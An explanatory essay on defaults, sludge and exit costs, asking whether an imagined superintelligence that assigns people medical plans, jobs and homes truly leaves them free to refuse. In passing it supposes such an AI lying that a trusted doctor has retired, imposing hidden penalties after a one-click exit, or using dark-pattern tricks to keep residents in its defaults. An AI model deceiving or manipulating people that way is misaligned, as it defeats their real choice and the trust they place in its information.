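# Sludge, opt-out costs and whether the freedom to refuse a superintelligence's defaults is real

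## Defaults, opting out and superintelligence

A default is what happens to a person who does nothing. An idle computer shows its screen saver after a delay the manufacturer chose, and most owners never change the delay, as the economist Richard Thaler noted in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2008). Whether an employee who ignores the pension form is enrolled in the plan depends on the default the employer chose. Opting out means taking a step to get something other than the default, such as ticking a box or phoning an office.

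Defaults interest economists and lawyers because they change where most people end up while leaving every option open. They raise a harder problem when a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at practically every intellectual task, sets them. It could set defaults for much of life and let anyone refuse them. How much freedom this gave people would depend largely on what they had to do or give up to refuse.

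### Why somebody has to pick a default

A change in American tax law let employees pay for parking at work out of untaxed income. The University of Chicago could have kept employees on the old arrangement until they returned a form, but it moved everyone to the cheaper one unless they objected. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) suspected that many of the university's professors, probably including themselves, would otherwise have lost the form in their offices and kept overpaying, although parking cost as much as $1,200 a year. That is a guess, but even if it is wrong, the university had to choose a default because payroll had to deduct the money one way or the other.

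Governments are in the same position. New Jersey gave motorists a standard insurance policy with a low premium and no right to sue, while Pennsylvania's standard policy cost more and included a full right to sue. Drivers in both states could switch. Sunstein and Thaler report that only about 20% of New Jersey drivers acquired the full right, while 75% of Pennsylvanians kept it. This difference of 55 percentage points is a default gap, meaning the share of people who end up with an option when it is the default minus the share who end up with it when it is not. A comparison of two states is limited evidence, but Sunstein and Thaler saw no reason to think that the two groups of drivers wanted different things, and controlled experiments found an effect in the same direction.

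Institutions could try to avoid choosing a default in several ways. A school cafeteria whose pupils take more of whatever comes early in the line could arrange the food at random, but Thaler points out that a random order also influences what they eat and makes everything hard to find. An institution could instead force people to choose, as Illinois does when it makes drivers tick a donor or non-donor box to renew a licence. Sunstein and Thaler reply that somebody has to impose that requirement too, and that it burdens people who would rather not choose. Requiring a choice also doesn't settle what happens to people who never answer. A driver who ticks neither box can go without a licence, but an unconscious patient who never picked a doctor will still either be treated or not. A third idea, to give people whatever they would have chosen anyway, works only where they have a settled preference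 that the default did not create, and the insurance figures suggest that many people don't have one.

Sunstein and Thaler conclude that a form of paternalism is inevitable, but their examples support only the weaker claim that institutions often cannot avoid influencing people. By their own definition, a policy is paternalistic only if it attempts to make the choosers better off, and an institution can instead pick a default by lot, from habit or for profit.

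### Nudges and libertarian paternalism

A nudge is a change in how someone presents options that steers people without removing any option or greatly changing the incentives to choose it. Thaler and Sunstein's book *Nudge* (2008) adds that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid". Putting fruit at eye level therefore counts as a nudge, while a ban does not, but other cases are less clear. Hansen (2016), in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, notes that Sunstein counts a five-cent charge for a plastic bag as a nudge, while Thaler and Sunstein exclude taxes, and asks what the objective difference is. The mental effort needed to avoid a nudge also seems to vary with a person's abilities. Hansen's own definition sets no threshold for how easy a nudge must be to avoid. He defines a nudge as working through people's habits, biases and limited attention, independently of any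 change in incentives, which include time and trouble. If people stay with a default because leaving takes an afternoon, then by this definition a nudge is not what keeps them there, even if the designer calls it one.

Libertarian paternalism is the view that institutions may steer people towards their own good provided that refusing stays easy. Sunstein and Thaler wrote that its most cautious forms impose only "trivial costs" on those who depart from the planner's preferred option. Thaler called the ideal "one-click paternalism" but conceded that opting out sometimes takes more than one click. Hansen traces a change in the standard for people's own good, from one "measured as objectively as possible" in an early article to one in which people are better off "as judged by themselves". Under the later standard, a refusal is some evidence that the default was wrong for the person who refused.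 In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein distinguishes two groups of opponents: coercive paternalists, who would rather ban harmful choices, and antipaternalists, who would at most teach people to choose better. He tells the first group that people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons, and the second that some design of choices is inevitable and that nudges leave people free. Both answers assume that people who want to opt out can do so.

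### A superintelligence as the default-setter

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to AI risk, defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. It predicts that such a system will cause human extinction if researchers build it with anything like present methods. In a much milder hypothetical case, the system assigns every resident of a country a medical plan, a job, a home and a budget for spending and saving, and anyone may refuse any part of the arrangement.

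This resembles libertarian paternalism applied to a whole life, and the AI strengthens the case for it in one respect. A standard objection to planners is that they don't know enough about the people they plan for, and a superintelligence might know a great deal. The other standard objection, that planners have bad motives, still applies. Sunstein and Thaler expect competition to discipline private default-setters, since a cafeteria that serves healthy but terrible food will struggle against its rivals. A single system that allocates all the housing and medicine has no rivals, so that safeguard is lost. Their other safeguard, which they recommend to planners confident of their own plans, is to let people reject a plan. This reduces the damage that a confused or ill-motivated plan can do, but only if opting out is easy enough that people can do it in practice.

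Easy refusal also has a drawback. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worried that the people least able to make good decisions might opt out of the technologies that would help them decide, and so fall further and further behind. Anyone who shares that worry has a respectable motive for making the opt-out a little harder to find.

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how much to hand over to such systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both defended human agency. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. According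 to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, considered its framing uncharitable and Amodei's denial consistent with his public record. Defaults are hard to classify under Amodei's distinction. Choosing one patient's medical plan is a task, but choosing everyone's plan, job, home and budget comes close to governing, even if everyone is allowed to refuse.

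### Deference and acceptance

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, discusses "handover", the idea that humanity should cede the direction of its future to a benevolent AI, and finds it difficult to see at what point most people would consent. Permission to refuse could be offered as an answer, based on two claims: if anyone may leave, the AI defers to people, and those who stay have agreed. The first claim is about the AI and the second is about the people who stay, so each needs its own test.

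Someone who sets a default defers formally when they declare that they are ready to yield to anyone who chooses otherwise. The deference is real only if people who want something else can also get it in practice. An AI can be completely sincere in letting people refuse its defaults while hardly anyone manages to get anything else.

People who stay with an AI's default have accepted it only if they stay because they agree with it. People also stay because they never noticed the choice, meant to deal with it later, or gave up halfway through the opt-out form.

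Both answers depend on the exit cost, which is everything a person gives up or goes through to opt out, including time, money, thought, stress and later penalties. Let *C* be a resident's exit cost and *G* the benefit she expects from the alternative before subtracting that cost, both in the same units. If she weighs the matter carefully, she leaves only when *G* is greater than *C*. People who would prefer the alternative but whose *G* is less than *C* stay, just as they would if the AI had forbidden them to leave. For them, the deference is only formal. An observer who sees a resident stay learns only that *G* is no greater than *C*, which comes close to showing that she sees nothing better when *C* is tiny, but shows almost nothing about whether she agrees when *C* is large.

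Real people weigh such things less carefully, so a low exit cost does not settle whether they accept a default. Sunstein, in *Libertarian Paternalism and the “Yeah, Whatever” Heuristic*, writes that a lot of people will stick with a default "even if a change is ridiculously simple to make". One reason he gives is inertia, because people have plenty to think about and put the decision off. The other is suggestion, because people suppose that someone sensible picked the default and go along with it. Inertia is not agreement, but suggestion is at least close to it, and it might be a reasonable attitude towards an adviser who knows far more than oneself.

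Whether the AI defers to residents is therefore a separate question from whether they have accepted its choices. If residents could leave with a click but have never thought about it, the AI defers to them, but they have not accepted its choices. A resident who has studied her plan and likes it has accepted it, even if the AI would have blocked her from leaving.

### A resident and her medical plan

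Suppose the AI has placed a resident in a medical plan, but she leans toward another plan because a doctor she trusts works there. She receives a notice that she may leave by filing a request. The notice is worded the same way in each of the following versions of this case.

In the one-click case, she presses a button, and the other plan starts that day on the same terms as for anyone else in it. The mechanical cost, the part of the exit cost that comes from carrying out the opt-out, is close to nothing. She still bears the information cost of finding out whether the default or an alternative suits her better. That cost may be considerable, because the best-informed adviser she could ask is the system that chose the default.

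Suppose a woman has to spend two hours filling in forms, proving her identity and waiting on the telephone to leave her default medical plan. The other plan's terms are the same as if she could switch with one click. If the change is worth less to her than two hours of trouble, she stays, even though she would have switched with a click. Two hours is a heavier burden for someone who is ill or works shifts, and ill people have the most at stake in a medical plan. Part of the process may protect her, for instance by stopping a stranger from cancelling her cover. Any part that is excessive or unjustified and keeps her from what she wants is sludge.

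**One click, then worse care.** She presses the same button, and afterwards she waits longer for appointments than she otherwise would. Anyone who counted clicks or timed the procedure would rate this exit as highly as the one-click version, because the longer waits start after the procedure has ended. If she does not know about them in advance, they will not deter her from leaving, but they will hurt her afterwards and deter her neighbours when they hear about them.

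The resident's worse care may not be a penalty for leaving, because a capable AI may simply have put her in the better plan to begin with. We can check by comparing her with a resident who has the same medical needs but whom the AI placed in the other plan from the start. If the two receive the same care, the resident who left has chosen a weaker plan, as she was free to do. If she waits longer than the other resident does, the extra wait is a penalty for having left.

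If residents can opt out with one click, the AI's deference is real for anyone who knows what she wants. If opting out takes two hours, its deference is real for residents who have the time and want the change badly enough, but only formal for the rest. If a penalty follows the click, a resident can't get what she wanted through any request, because she wanted the other plan on the same terms as its ordinary members.

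## What sludge is, and when friction is justified

A woman who spends two hours on forms and phone queues to leave her default medical plan has faced friction. Whether that friction is also sludge depends on the definition. Under some definitions sludge is always bad, so a useful delay doesn't count. Under others every delay is sludge, and people still have to ask whether a particular delay is worth having.

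### Rival definitions

Thaler introduced the word "sludge" to behavioural economics in *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), an editorial for the journal *Science*. He used it for "nudging for evil", which makes wise decisions harder. According to *What is sludge?* (Newall, 2022), one of his examples was Bernie Madoff, the American financier who paid his earlier investors with the money of later ones. Madoff's fraud did not depend on forms or queues, so this example suggests that sludge need not involve friction. But in Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, Thaler gave its defining characteristics as "Friction and bad intentions". A definition he and Sunstein published in 2021, quoted in *Sludge, transaction benefits, and cognitive institutions* (Frolov, 2026), also requires friction, and covers only friction that makes it harder for people to get something that would leave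 them better off "by their own lights".

Sunstein (2018), in *Sludge and Ordeals*, used the word for any friction between people and what they are trying to do, and said it can do good as well as harm. By 2020 he had narrowed it to excessive or unjustified friction, but that same year he and a co-author were looking for the optimal amount of sludge. Shahab and Lades (2021), in *Sludge and transaction costs*, point out that these two ideas clash, because the optimal amount of something excessive is zero. The narrower definition is more useful for judging an opt-out because it reserves the word for friction that should be removed. Its drawback is that one must decide whether a form is justified before calling it sludge.

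Shahab and Lades avoid that difficulty by leaving justification out of their definition. They start from transaction costs, the economists' term for the costs of making an exchange, apart from the cost of producing the goods. They define sludge as any aspect of the design of a choice that leads people to experience costs. Newall reads them as counting only friction against beneficial acts, but they say that net benefit is irrelevant to whether something is sludge. Because they define sludge by experience, the same form can be sludge for a worried, overstretched applicant but not for her neighbour, and an inspector cannot find it without asking the people who fill in the form.

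Their definition excludes legal fees and administrative charges, because these do not come from the way somebody presents a choice. By the same reasoning, the resident who leaves her plan with one click and then waits longer for appointments has not faced sludge, because the penalty lies in the terms of her care. Frolov thinks this definition is too narrow. He extends sludge to friction from institutions and rules, including charges, and wants researchers to count who gains from it as well as who loses.

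The economist Stuart Mills gives the broadest account of sludge in *Nudge/sludge symmetry* (2020). He argues that when a nudge lowers the friction of one option, it raises the relative friction of the others. A supermarket that moves fruit to the front therefore also imposes sludge on crisps. Mills counts unpleasant feelings, social pressure and obscurity as friction, as well as effort. Sludge in this sense is as likely to help as to harm, so he calls nudges and sludge "Pareto" when they benefit the person they affect and "rent-seeking" when they make that person worse off. Newall objects that these labels then matter more than the words nudge and sludge, which come to mean nearly the same thing. If Mills is right, every default imposes sludge on its alternatives, and an AI could not remove all the sludge from a medical plan without removing the default.

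Newall proposes defining sludge as the mirror image of a nudge, so that it covers any technique that influences people in ways that make them worse off, as judged by themselves. He argues that people can misuse social influence as easily as friction. He also thinks a word for excessive friction alone adds little, since advisers on nudging have always recommended making things easy.

### Four cases

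The table applies each definition to four cases. Some of the verdicts are the writers' own and others are inferences from what they wrote.

| Definition of sludge | Subscription with phone-only cancellation | Graphic cigarette warning | Waiting period before an irreversible act | Madoff's fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging for bad ends (*Nudge, not sludge*) | Yes | No | No, if it helps people | Yes |
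| Any friction, good or bad (Sunstein) | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Excessive or unjustified friction | Yes, unless the call serves a good purpose | No | Only if it is longer than it need be | No |
| Design that people experience as costly (Shahab and Lades) | Yes, for anyone the call troubles | Yes, for anyone it distresses | Yes, for anyone the wait burdens | Doubtful |
| Friction relative to other options (Stuart Mills) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
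| Any technique that leaves people worse off by their own judgement (Newall) | Yes | Not for smokers who are glad of it | Not for people who are glad of it | Yes |

Subscriptions that are hard to cancel are the easy case to judge. In *The Power of Nudges, for Good and Bad*, Thaler describes a newspaper that offered him a month's trial for £1 so that he could read a review of his own book. The price would then rise to £26 a month unless he gave 15 days' notice by telephoning London, at his own expense and during British business hours. He guessed that he would forget for several months and end up paying at least £100 for one article. The newspaper took his card details online, which weakens any argument that it needed a phone call to check who was cancelling. The practice is not rare. Sunstein cites the British charity Citizens Advice, which analysed cases of unwanted subscriptions and found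 that companies had at first refused nine out of ten customers who tried to cancel. Those customers lost an average of £160 in three months. The charity's cases probably overstate the rate of refusal, since people who cancel without trouble have little reason to contact it.

The definitions differ on whether the cigarette warning is sludge. A picture of a diseased lung does not slow anyone down at the till, so it is hard to call it friction in the way that forms and queues are. Mills still counts it as sludge because disgust discourages smoking much as a queue would. Newall replies that removing the picture would then be a nudge, even though it would leave a smoker who is struggling to quit worse off. Newall's own standard gives no single answer either, because a contented smoker may judge that the picture only spoils her enjoyment.

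Thaler would probably call a helpful waiting period a nudge, while Sunstein would call it sludge and might defend it. Newall infers Thaler's view from his early work on Christmas clubs, savings accounts that paid no interest and locked money away until December, which people used to stop themselves from spending their savings. A legally required wait is harder to classify because, as Frolov notes, many researchers exclude bans and mandates from the subject.

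Madoff's fraud is the most awkward case for anyone who judges an opt-out by its friction. Shahab and Lades include designs that lead customers to overrate a product, but they also require that people experience a cost, and a deceived investor feels none until the money has gone. Suppose the AI falsely tells a resident that her trusted doctor has retired. The opt-out button still works, but she stays. Definitions based on friction would not count this as sludge, yet it defeats her choice as thoroughly as disabling the button would. Low friction therefore doesn't show that people have a real way out unless what they hear about the alternatives is also true.

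### Administrative burden and dark patterns

Administrative burden, a close relative of sludge studied in public administration, is people's experience of dealing with the state as onerous. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who have done much of the work on it, divide it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Finding out that a housing grant exists is a learning cost, and gathering the documents and paying for copies is a compliance cost. The psychological costs are stress, stigma and loss of autonomy, which can be enough on their own to stop people from applying. In an interview for the Civil Service College's *Nudge and Sludge*, the behavioural scientist Dilip Soman says that some Latin American housing subsidies depend on how bad a home is, and that many people do not claim them because they are embarrassed to describe how they live.

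Administrative burden arises in dealings with the state, while sludge can also occur in private business, for example in a newspaper's cancellation line. A burden can also be heavy but necessary, like some of the work of a tax return, and under the narrow definition it then isn't sludge. Shahab and Lades set necessity aside and treat administrative burden as a subset of sludge.

Sunstein reports that Americans spent 9.78 billion hours on federal paperwork in 2015, about three quarters of them for the Treasury, which collects taxes. At $20 an hour, that time was worth $195.6 billion. He accepts that nobody can tell from such official totals how much of the paperwork was needed, so they measure the overall burden but not the sludge.

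*Dark patterns and sludge audits* (Mills, Whittle and colleagues, 2023) defines dark patterns as features of websites and apps that harm users and benefit vendors. A buried cancel button is both a dark pattern and sludge, but many dark patterns contain no friction. A pre-ticked box adds a customer to a mailing list without any effort from her, and a notice that other people keep booking the same hotel room pressures her to book quickly. Unlike sludge, which obstructs people from doing what they want, these designs make it too easy for them to take a step they don't want.

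Newall's best example comes from British online gambling sites, which let customers cap their monthly deposits. The menu for setting the cap suggested amounts of up to £100,000. When the Behavioural Insights Team, which began as a British government unit for applying behavioural science, replaced the menu with an empty box, the average limit fell by 40%. Friction cannot explain the difference, because the menu was, if anything, quicker to use than the box.

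An AI with nothing to sell might use the same tricks to keep residents in plans it rates as good for them. Residents would lose the same control, although the tricks would not strictly be dark patterns because no vendor would benefit.

### Arguments for friction

The most common defence of friction is that it gives people a chance to think again. Programs ask whether users really want to delete a file or send an email with no subject line. Answering takes a second, and the question catches careless mistakes. It does much less for someone who is angry or infatuated and will click "yes" at once. Waiting periods are meant for such cases, and Sunstein lists several. A divorce in Massachusetts becomes final only 90 days after the first judgment, and a gun buyer in California must wait ten days. In Florida a marriage licence takes effect after three days, unless the couple take a four-hour course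 on marriage.

A wait can check an impulse. Suppose a person has present bias, meaning she gives extra weight to costs and benefits she feels now, and suppose she counts all later ones at half their value. An act that brings 10 units of relief today and 15 units of harm next year seems worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, so she does it. If she must ask ten days ahead, both the relief and the harm are in the future when she decides. The act is then worth 0.5 × (10 − 15) = −2.5 to her, so she doesn't ask.

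Paperwork affects the same person differently. Suppose a better medical plan will bring her 10 units of benefit later, and the forms take 6 units of effort today. The change is worth making, but she counts the later benefit as only 5, so she puts the forms off, and tomorrow she will face the same calculation. An AI that fears residents will leave their plans in anger therefore has a reason to add a short delay, which restrains people acting on impulse, but no reason to add a form, which holds back people who tend to put things off.

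A second defence is that forms keep out people who do not qualify. Sunstein imagines that automatic enrolment would give a benefit to 200,000 people who are entitled to it and 200,001 who are not. Someone who only counted mistakes would keep the form, because automatic enrolment would create one more mistake than it corrected. Someone who noticed that the extra recipients were nearly as poor as the rest might drop it, and someone strict about public money might keep it even if entitled recipients far outnumbered the others. Sunstein thinks the strictest position is very hard to defend but accepts that reasonable people will differ over the balance.

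This defence applies poorly to opting out. Nobody has to qualify to refuse, so the defence supports only an identity check.

Forms can also protect privacy. American school districts now enrol poor children for free meals without an application, in most states by comparing pupils' names with the list of families on food assistance. In the school year 2014–15 this reached more than 11 million children, about 91% of those eligible. It works because officials already know who is poor and share the information. A parent who distrusted them might prefer to fill in a form and decide what to disclose. How much privacy a form protects depends on what the institution already knows. Making a resident retype a medical history the AI already has doesn't protect her privacy, but asking her permission before sending it to another clinic does.

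### Ordeals

When something is scarce, friction can ration it. Economists call a burden that does this an ordeal, and the idea goes back at least to *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser, 1982). People who will queue for hours or struggle through a long application presumably want the thing badly. A price sorts people in a similar way, but it favours those with money, while an ordeal, as Sunstein notes, works against those who are short of time.

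Suppose a clinic has too few places and makes applicants queue for three hours. A patient who values a place at £100 and her time at £10 an hour gives up £30 worth of time and joins the queue. Another, who values her time at the same rate but a place at only £20, stays at home. The place goes to the patient who values it more, and the clinic does not have to examine anybody.

Now suppose the first patient is in pain, or about to lose a shift, so that each hour of queueing costs her £40. The three-hour queue would cost her £120, so she stays away. A retired neighbour who values a place at £20 and his time at £5 an hour gives up only £15 by queueing, so he gets the place. A queue selects people by the benefit they expect minus what queueing costs them, so it selects the neediest only if their need doesn't make queueing much harder. The hours spent queueing also benefit no one, whereas a fee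 would have given the clinic some money.

People in need often find ordeals harder. Applicants for American student aid have to complete a long federal form that asks for information many of them don't have, some of it from their parents' tax returns. Sunstein reports that many give up, and that simplifying the form greatly raises the chance that students from low-income families apply and eventually enrol in college. The form was therefore deterring people the aid was meant for. He also cites Gupta (2017), on welfare applications in India, as evidence that ordeals sometimes screen out the people in greatest need. But he allows that a demanding application may be a reasonable screen for something like job training, where persistence suggests that a person will benefit.

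People who give up on a form may want what it offers as much as those who finish it. Sunstein describes a study by Joshua Tasoff and Robert Letzler in which people could claim money by posting a form within 30 days. They put their chances of doing so at about 80%, but only 31% did. Telling them how rarely others had managed it made no difference, and neither did two reminders. When the researchers removed the need to print and sign a certification page, the share rose to about 54%. The money may not have mattered much to anyone, so the figures might not carry over to medical care. Even so, the printing step probably stopped some people who wanted the money.

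Rationing is an argument for making an AI's default harder to leave only where leaving uses up something scarce. Refusing a savings plan usually takes nothing from anyone else, but switching to a popular doctor takes up one of her limited places. Even then, friction is a strange way to ration those places, since residents whom the AI assigned to her by default never face it. If her places are scarce, the AI should apply the same test of need to everyone who wants one.

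### When the default-setter means well

Suppose the AI sincerely wants residents to be healthy and makes every request to change medical plan wait ten days. Sunstein suggests that officials who cannot put a money value on a burden's costs and benefits should at least ask whether it is proportionate, meaning that a significant burden serves a significant purpose. He also reads the American Paperwork Reduction Act as requiring agencies to choose the least burdensome method that achieves their goal. The wait could fail the first test if residents can easily switch back, because a hasty change would then do little harm. It could fail the second if a one-day wait would catch as many mistakes, which would make the other nine days sludge.

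On the tenth day, the AI could let the request take effect automatically unless the resident had withdrawn it. If she instead had to come back and confirm it, the AI would stop people who had forgotten as well as people who had changed their minds, and it could not tell them apart. The wait should also apply in both directions. An AI that makes people wait to leave its default but lets them return at once guards against haste in only one direction, so it would have to show that leaving is more dangerous. Some residents need their doctor this week, so a fair rule would have an exception for urgent cases.

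None of these questions is about motives. A gun shop that took ten days to serve customers because it was short of staff would delay them as long as California's waiting period does. Well-meaning people also produce sludge by accident. Shahab and Lades describe paperwork that builds up over the years without anyone intending it, and Soman blames an "empathy gap" between those who design a process and those who go through it. A superintelligence might not have this gap, since it could probably predict where on a form each resident would give up, but then it couldn't claim it hadn't known they would.

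A good purpose doesn't settle whether a burden is justified either, because people can disagree about what the burden is for. Sunstein, writing while the US Constitution still protected a right to abortion, gave the example of the requirements women had to meet before having one. Some people saw these as a legitimate way to protect women from regret or to protect fetal life, while others saw them as an effort to discourage women from exercising a right.

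Good intentions can make friction look better than it is. An AI that is certain it has chosen the right plan will count everyone who gives up on leaving as a mistake avoided, so it will always see a longer form as an improvement. Thaler told Quartz that "you can never be certain" a nudge is for good, which is a reason to have someone other than the designer judge the results.

The residents are the obvious people to judge the delay if the standard is whether they are better off in their own view. The AI could lift the delay for a randomly chosen group and later ask everyone who had applied to leave, including those who gave up, whether they were content with the outcome. If the delay had spared people changes they would have regretted, a smaller share of those who had to wait would be unhappy than of those who didn't. If many of those who gave up still wanted the other plan, the delay would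 have been sludge for them, even if the AI meant well.

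## What it costs a person to leave a default

A resident who weighs things carefully leaves her medical plan when her expected gain, *G*, exceeds her exit cost, *C*. Forms, phone calls and delays are the visible part of *C*, but the hidden part can be much larger. People don't always follow the rule of leaving when *G* exceeds *C*. They sometimes put off changes that are plainly worth the trouble, or make changes without knowing whether they will gain.

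### The parts of the exit cost

The economist David Friedman once received a bill from Oberlin College, where his daughter was a student, that included an unexplained $10 for a "Green Edge Fund". He searched online and found that the payment was optional. He paid the rest, and the college billed him twice more for the $10. The next term's bill came with a waiver form, which his daughter had to sign and hand in during the first two weeks of the semester. The repeat bills and the form were mechanical costs. The search was an information cost, and it mattered more, because parents who did not know the charge was optional could not refuse it. Friedman also cites a 2013 letter to the student newspaper opposing another Oberlin charge, this one for $8. According to the letter, only 13% of students knew they could get that money back.

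In *Rethinking Nudge* (2020), Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that writers on defaults have concentrated on mechanical costs and neglected information costs. An employee can change her pension contribution by ticking a box when she starts a job, but to choose the right rate she has to project her income over her whole career and estimate what she will need in old age. A resident choosing a medical plan has a similar problem, because the plan's value depends on illnesses she hasn't had yet. Information costs also add up across decisions. An evening of reading is reasonable for a pension, but nobody can spend an evening on each of a hundred defaults. People must therefore also decide which defaults deserve the effort, often without knowing much about how to choose them.

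Some exit costs are social. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar cite the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein, who observed that people negotiating a contract may hesitate to propose a change to a standard term even when it would benefit both sides. The other side might take the request as a sign that the person asking is likely to insist on their legal rights. A resident who asks for a different doctor might worry that her current doctor will take offence, or that the AI will treat her as a difficult patient from then on.

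Other costs are emotional. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people feel a bad outcome more strongly when it results from something they did than from doing nothing. If the resident rejects the default plan and the treatment she picked fails, she may blame herself rather than bad luck.

Kahneman and Tversky found that people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, and a default can determine which features of a plan a person sees as losses. Suppose a woman's default health plan has shorter waits, which she values at £60, while the other plan has a doctor she trusts, which she values at £100. If she counts losses double, leaving the default feels like gaining £100 and losing £120, so she stays even if leaving is free. Had she started in the other plan, she would have stayed there too, because leaving it would have felt like gaining £60 and losing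 £200.

It is hard to know whether that extra weight is a real cost or a mistake. Goldin and Reck, in *Optimal defaults with normative ambiguity*, study a planner who sees people staying with a default but can't tell whether they have a genuine preference or are making an error. If the preference is genuine, the best policy tends to be the default that the fewest people will leave, but if people are making an error, it tends to be getting them to choose actively. The resident is right to stay if she would go on missing the shorter waits as much as she expects, but if she would stop minding within a week, her fear of the loss has kept her from a better plan.

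### Defaults read as advice

The resident may also wonder why the AI put her in this plan. Suppose she values access to her trusted doctor at £50 but thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI had a medical reason for its choice, in which case leaving would do £200 worth of damage to her health. Her expected gain from leaving is 50 − 0.3 × 200 = −£10, so she stays even if leaving is free. This doubt lowers *G* and leaves *C* unchanged, but it can keep her in the plan just as a form would, and making the opt-out button easier to use doesn't help. She needs to know whether the AI had a medical reason, and she can find out with little effort if the AI tells her and she can believe it.

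People do read defaults as recommendations. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving and concluded that defaults affect choices partly by revealing what policymakers think. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a replication of three of these studies with 602 Americans, confirmed their results. Participants inferred policymakers' attitudes even when the policymakers had set no default. They also saw a default of non-enrolment as more like having no default than a default of enrolment was. So when an AI assigns everyone a plan, people probably take that as a stronger recommendation than when it leaves them without one. These experiments are better evidence of what people infer from defaults than of how many people keep real defaults because of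 those inferences.

Following a default can be rational, as Friedman argues with the example of a pension. An employee can switch with very little effort, but finding out whether she should takes a lot. If her employer probably chose the default that most employees prefer, she can treat it as evidence of what suits people like her without doing the research herself. Friedman adds that this reasoning fails once people learn that a government is choosing defaults to steer them, because the default is then evidence only of what the government wants.

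An AI that knows a resident's medical history could choose a default health plan that is much better evidence of what suits her than an employer's default would be. But it might instead have chosen the plan to spread patients evenly across clinics, and she can't tell which from the plan itself. For its defaults to inform people without misleading them into staying, the AI has to say which ones are advice about the individual and which are for administrative convenience.

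### Why small costs can hold people for years

Present bias explains how a £10 chore could keep someone from a gain of £365, which is impossible under the simple rule. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), illustrate it with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They suppose that virtually everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that most would be apt to put the work off once 1 April arrived.

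*Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Sarver, 2024) sets out the standard model, in which a person multiplies all later costs and benefits by β, a number below 1. Ordinary discounting also shrinks them a little further with each period of delay, but this matters little from one day to the next, so the following calculation leaves it out.

Suppose leaving a default costs the resident *c* on the day she does it and brings her *b* a day from the next day until some fixed date *N* days from now. She wrongly expects that if she doesn't act today she will act tomorrow. From today's point of view, her two options are worth:

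- acting today: −*c* + β*Nb*
- acting tomorrow: −β*c* + β(*N* − 1)*b*

By waiting, she moves the chore into the future, where it counts for less, and gives up one day's benefit. She acts today only if the first amount is larger. Subtracting the second from the first leaves β*b* − (1 − β)*c*, so she acts only if

*c* < β*b* / (1 − β).

*N* has dropped out, so the total gain has no effect on whether she acts today.

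With β = 0.7 and *b* = £1, the limit is 0.7 / 0.3, or about £2.33. Suppose the chore costs £10 and would bring her £365 over a year. Acting today seems to her to be worth −10 + 0.7 × 365 = £245.50, and acting tomorrow 0.7 × (−10 + 364) = £247.80. Both are far better than never acting, but acting tomorrow looks £2.30 better than acting today, so she waits. The next day she makes the same comparison and waits again. Without present bias (β = 1), acting today would be worth £355 and acting tomorrow £354, so she would act at once.

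If people delay in this way, the exit cost is trivial only if it is small compared with what they lose by waiting one more day. A designer who instead compares the £10 chore with the £365 gain would wrongly call it trivial. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) argue more generally in *Choice and Procrastination* that whether a person ever completes a task depends on how its immediate cost compares with "the benefits forgone by brief delay".

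The argument also depends on the resident's mistaken belief about tomorrow. If she knows exactly how present-biased she will be, she doesn't delay forever. As she weighs it today, putting the chore off saves her £3 and each day of delay costs her 70p, so she would accept a delay of four days but not five. If she foresees a delay of five days or more, she does the chore today. Otherwise she might delay for a few days, but she would lose only a few pounds.

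A small mistake about her future willpower can change this. Suppose her β is 0.7 but she believes it will be 0.75 from tomorrow. She then expects her future self to tolerate a delay of three days at most, and concludes that if she skips today she will act within four days. Today she finds four days acceptable, so she waits, and tomorrow she reasons the same way. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that however slight the misjudgement, there is some task that a person will put off forever. They think people have some insight into their own habits, since some people join Christmas clubs or go to alcohol clinics to restrain themselves. But they think people still overestimate their future willpower.

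O'Donoghue and Rabin call endless delay an artefact of their simple model. In real life, deadlines force people to act, and some people eventually notice that they keep putting the task off. However, O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that people learn this slowly and don't apply the lesson elsewhere.

Whether the resident delays also depends on the value of β. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies and estimated β at 0.938 for money and 0.750 (95% confidence interval 0.643 to 0.857) for non-monetary rewards. At 0.75 the limit in the example is £3, but at 0.938 it is about £15, so the resident would do the £10 chore at once. Cheung and colleagues found that present bias for effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards such as consumption. A β of 0.7 is therefore probably too low for a typical chore, though the resident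 would still put this one off with any β below about 0.91.

The formula implies that being free to leave on any day can make a person less likely to leave, because putting it off for one more day costs so little. Suppose the AI instead accepts requests to change plan only on the first of each month. Missing a date then costs the resident about £30, so her limit rises to about £70, and she does the £10 chore on the first date she can. But a monthly window would be a poor remedy, because anyone who needed to leave on the second of the month would have to wait until the next. Cutting the chore to less than £2.33 would help her without making anyone wait.

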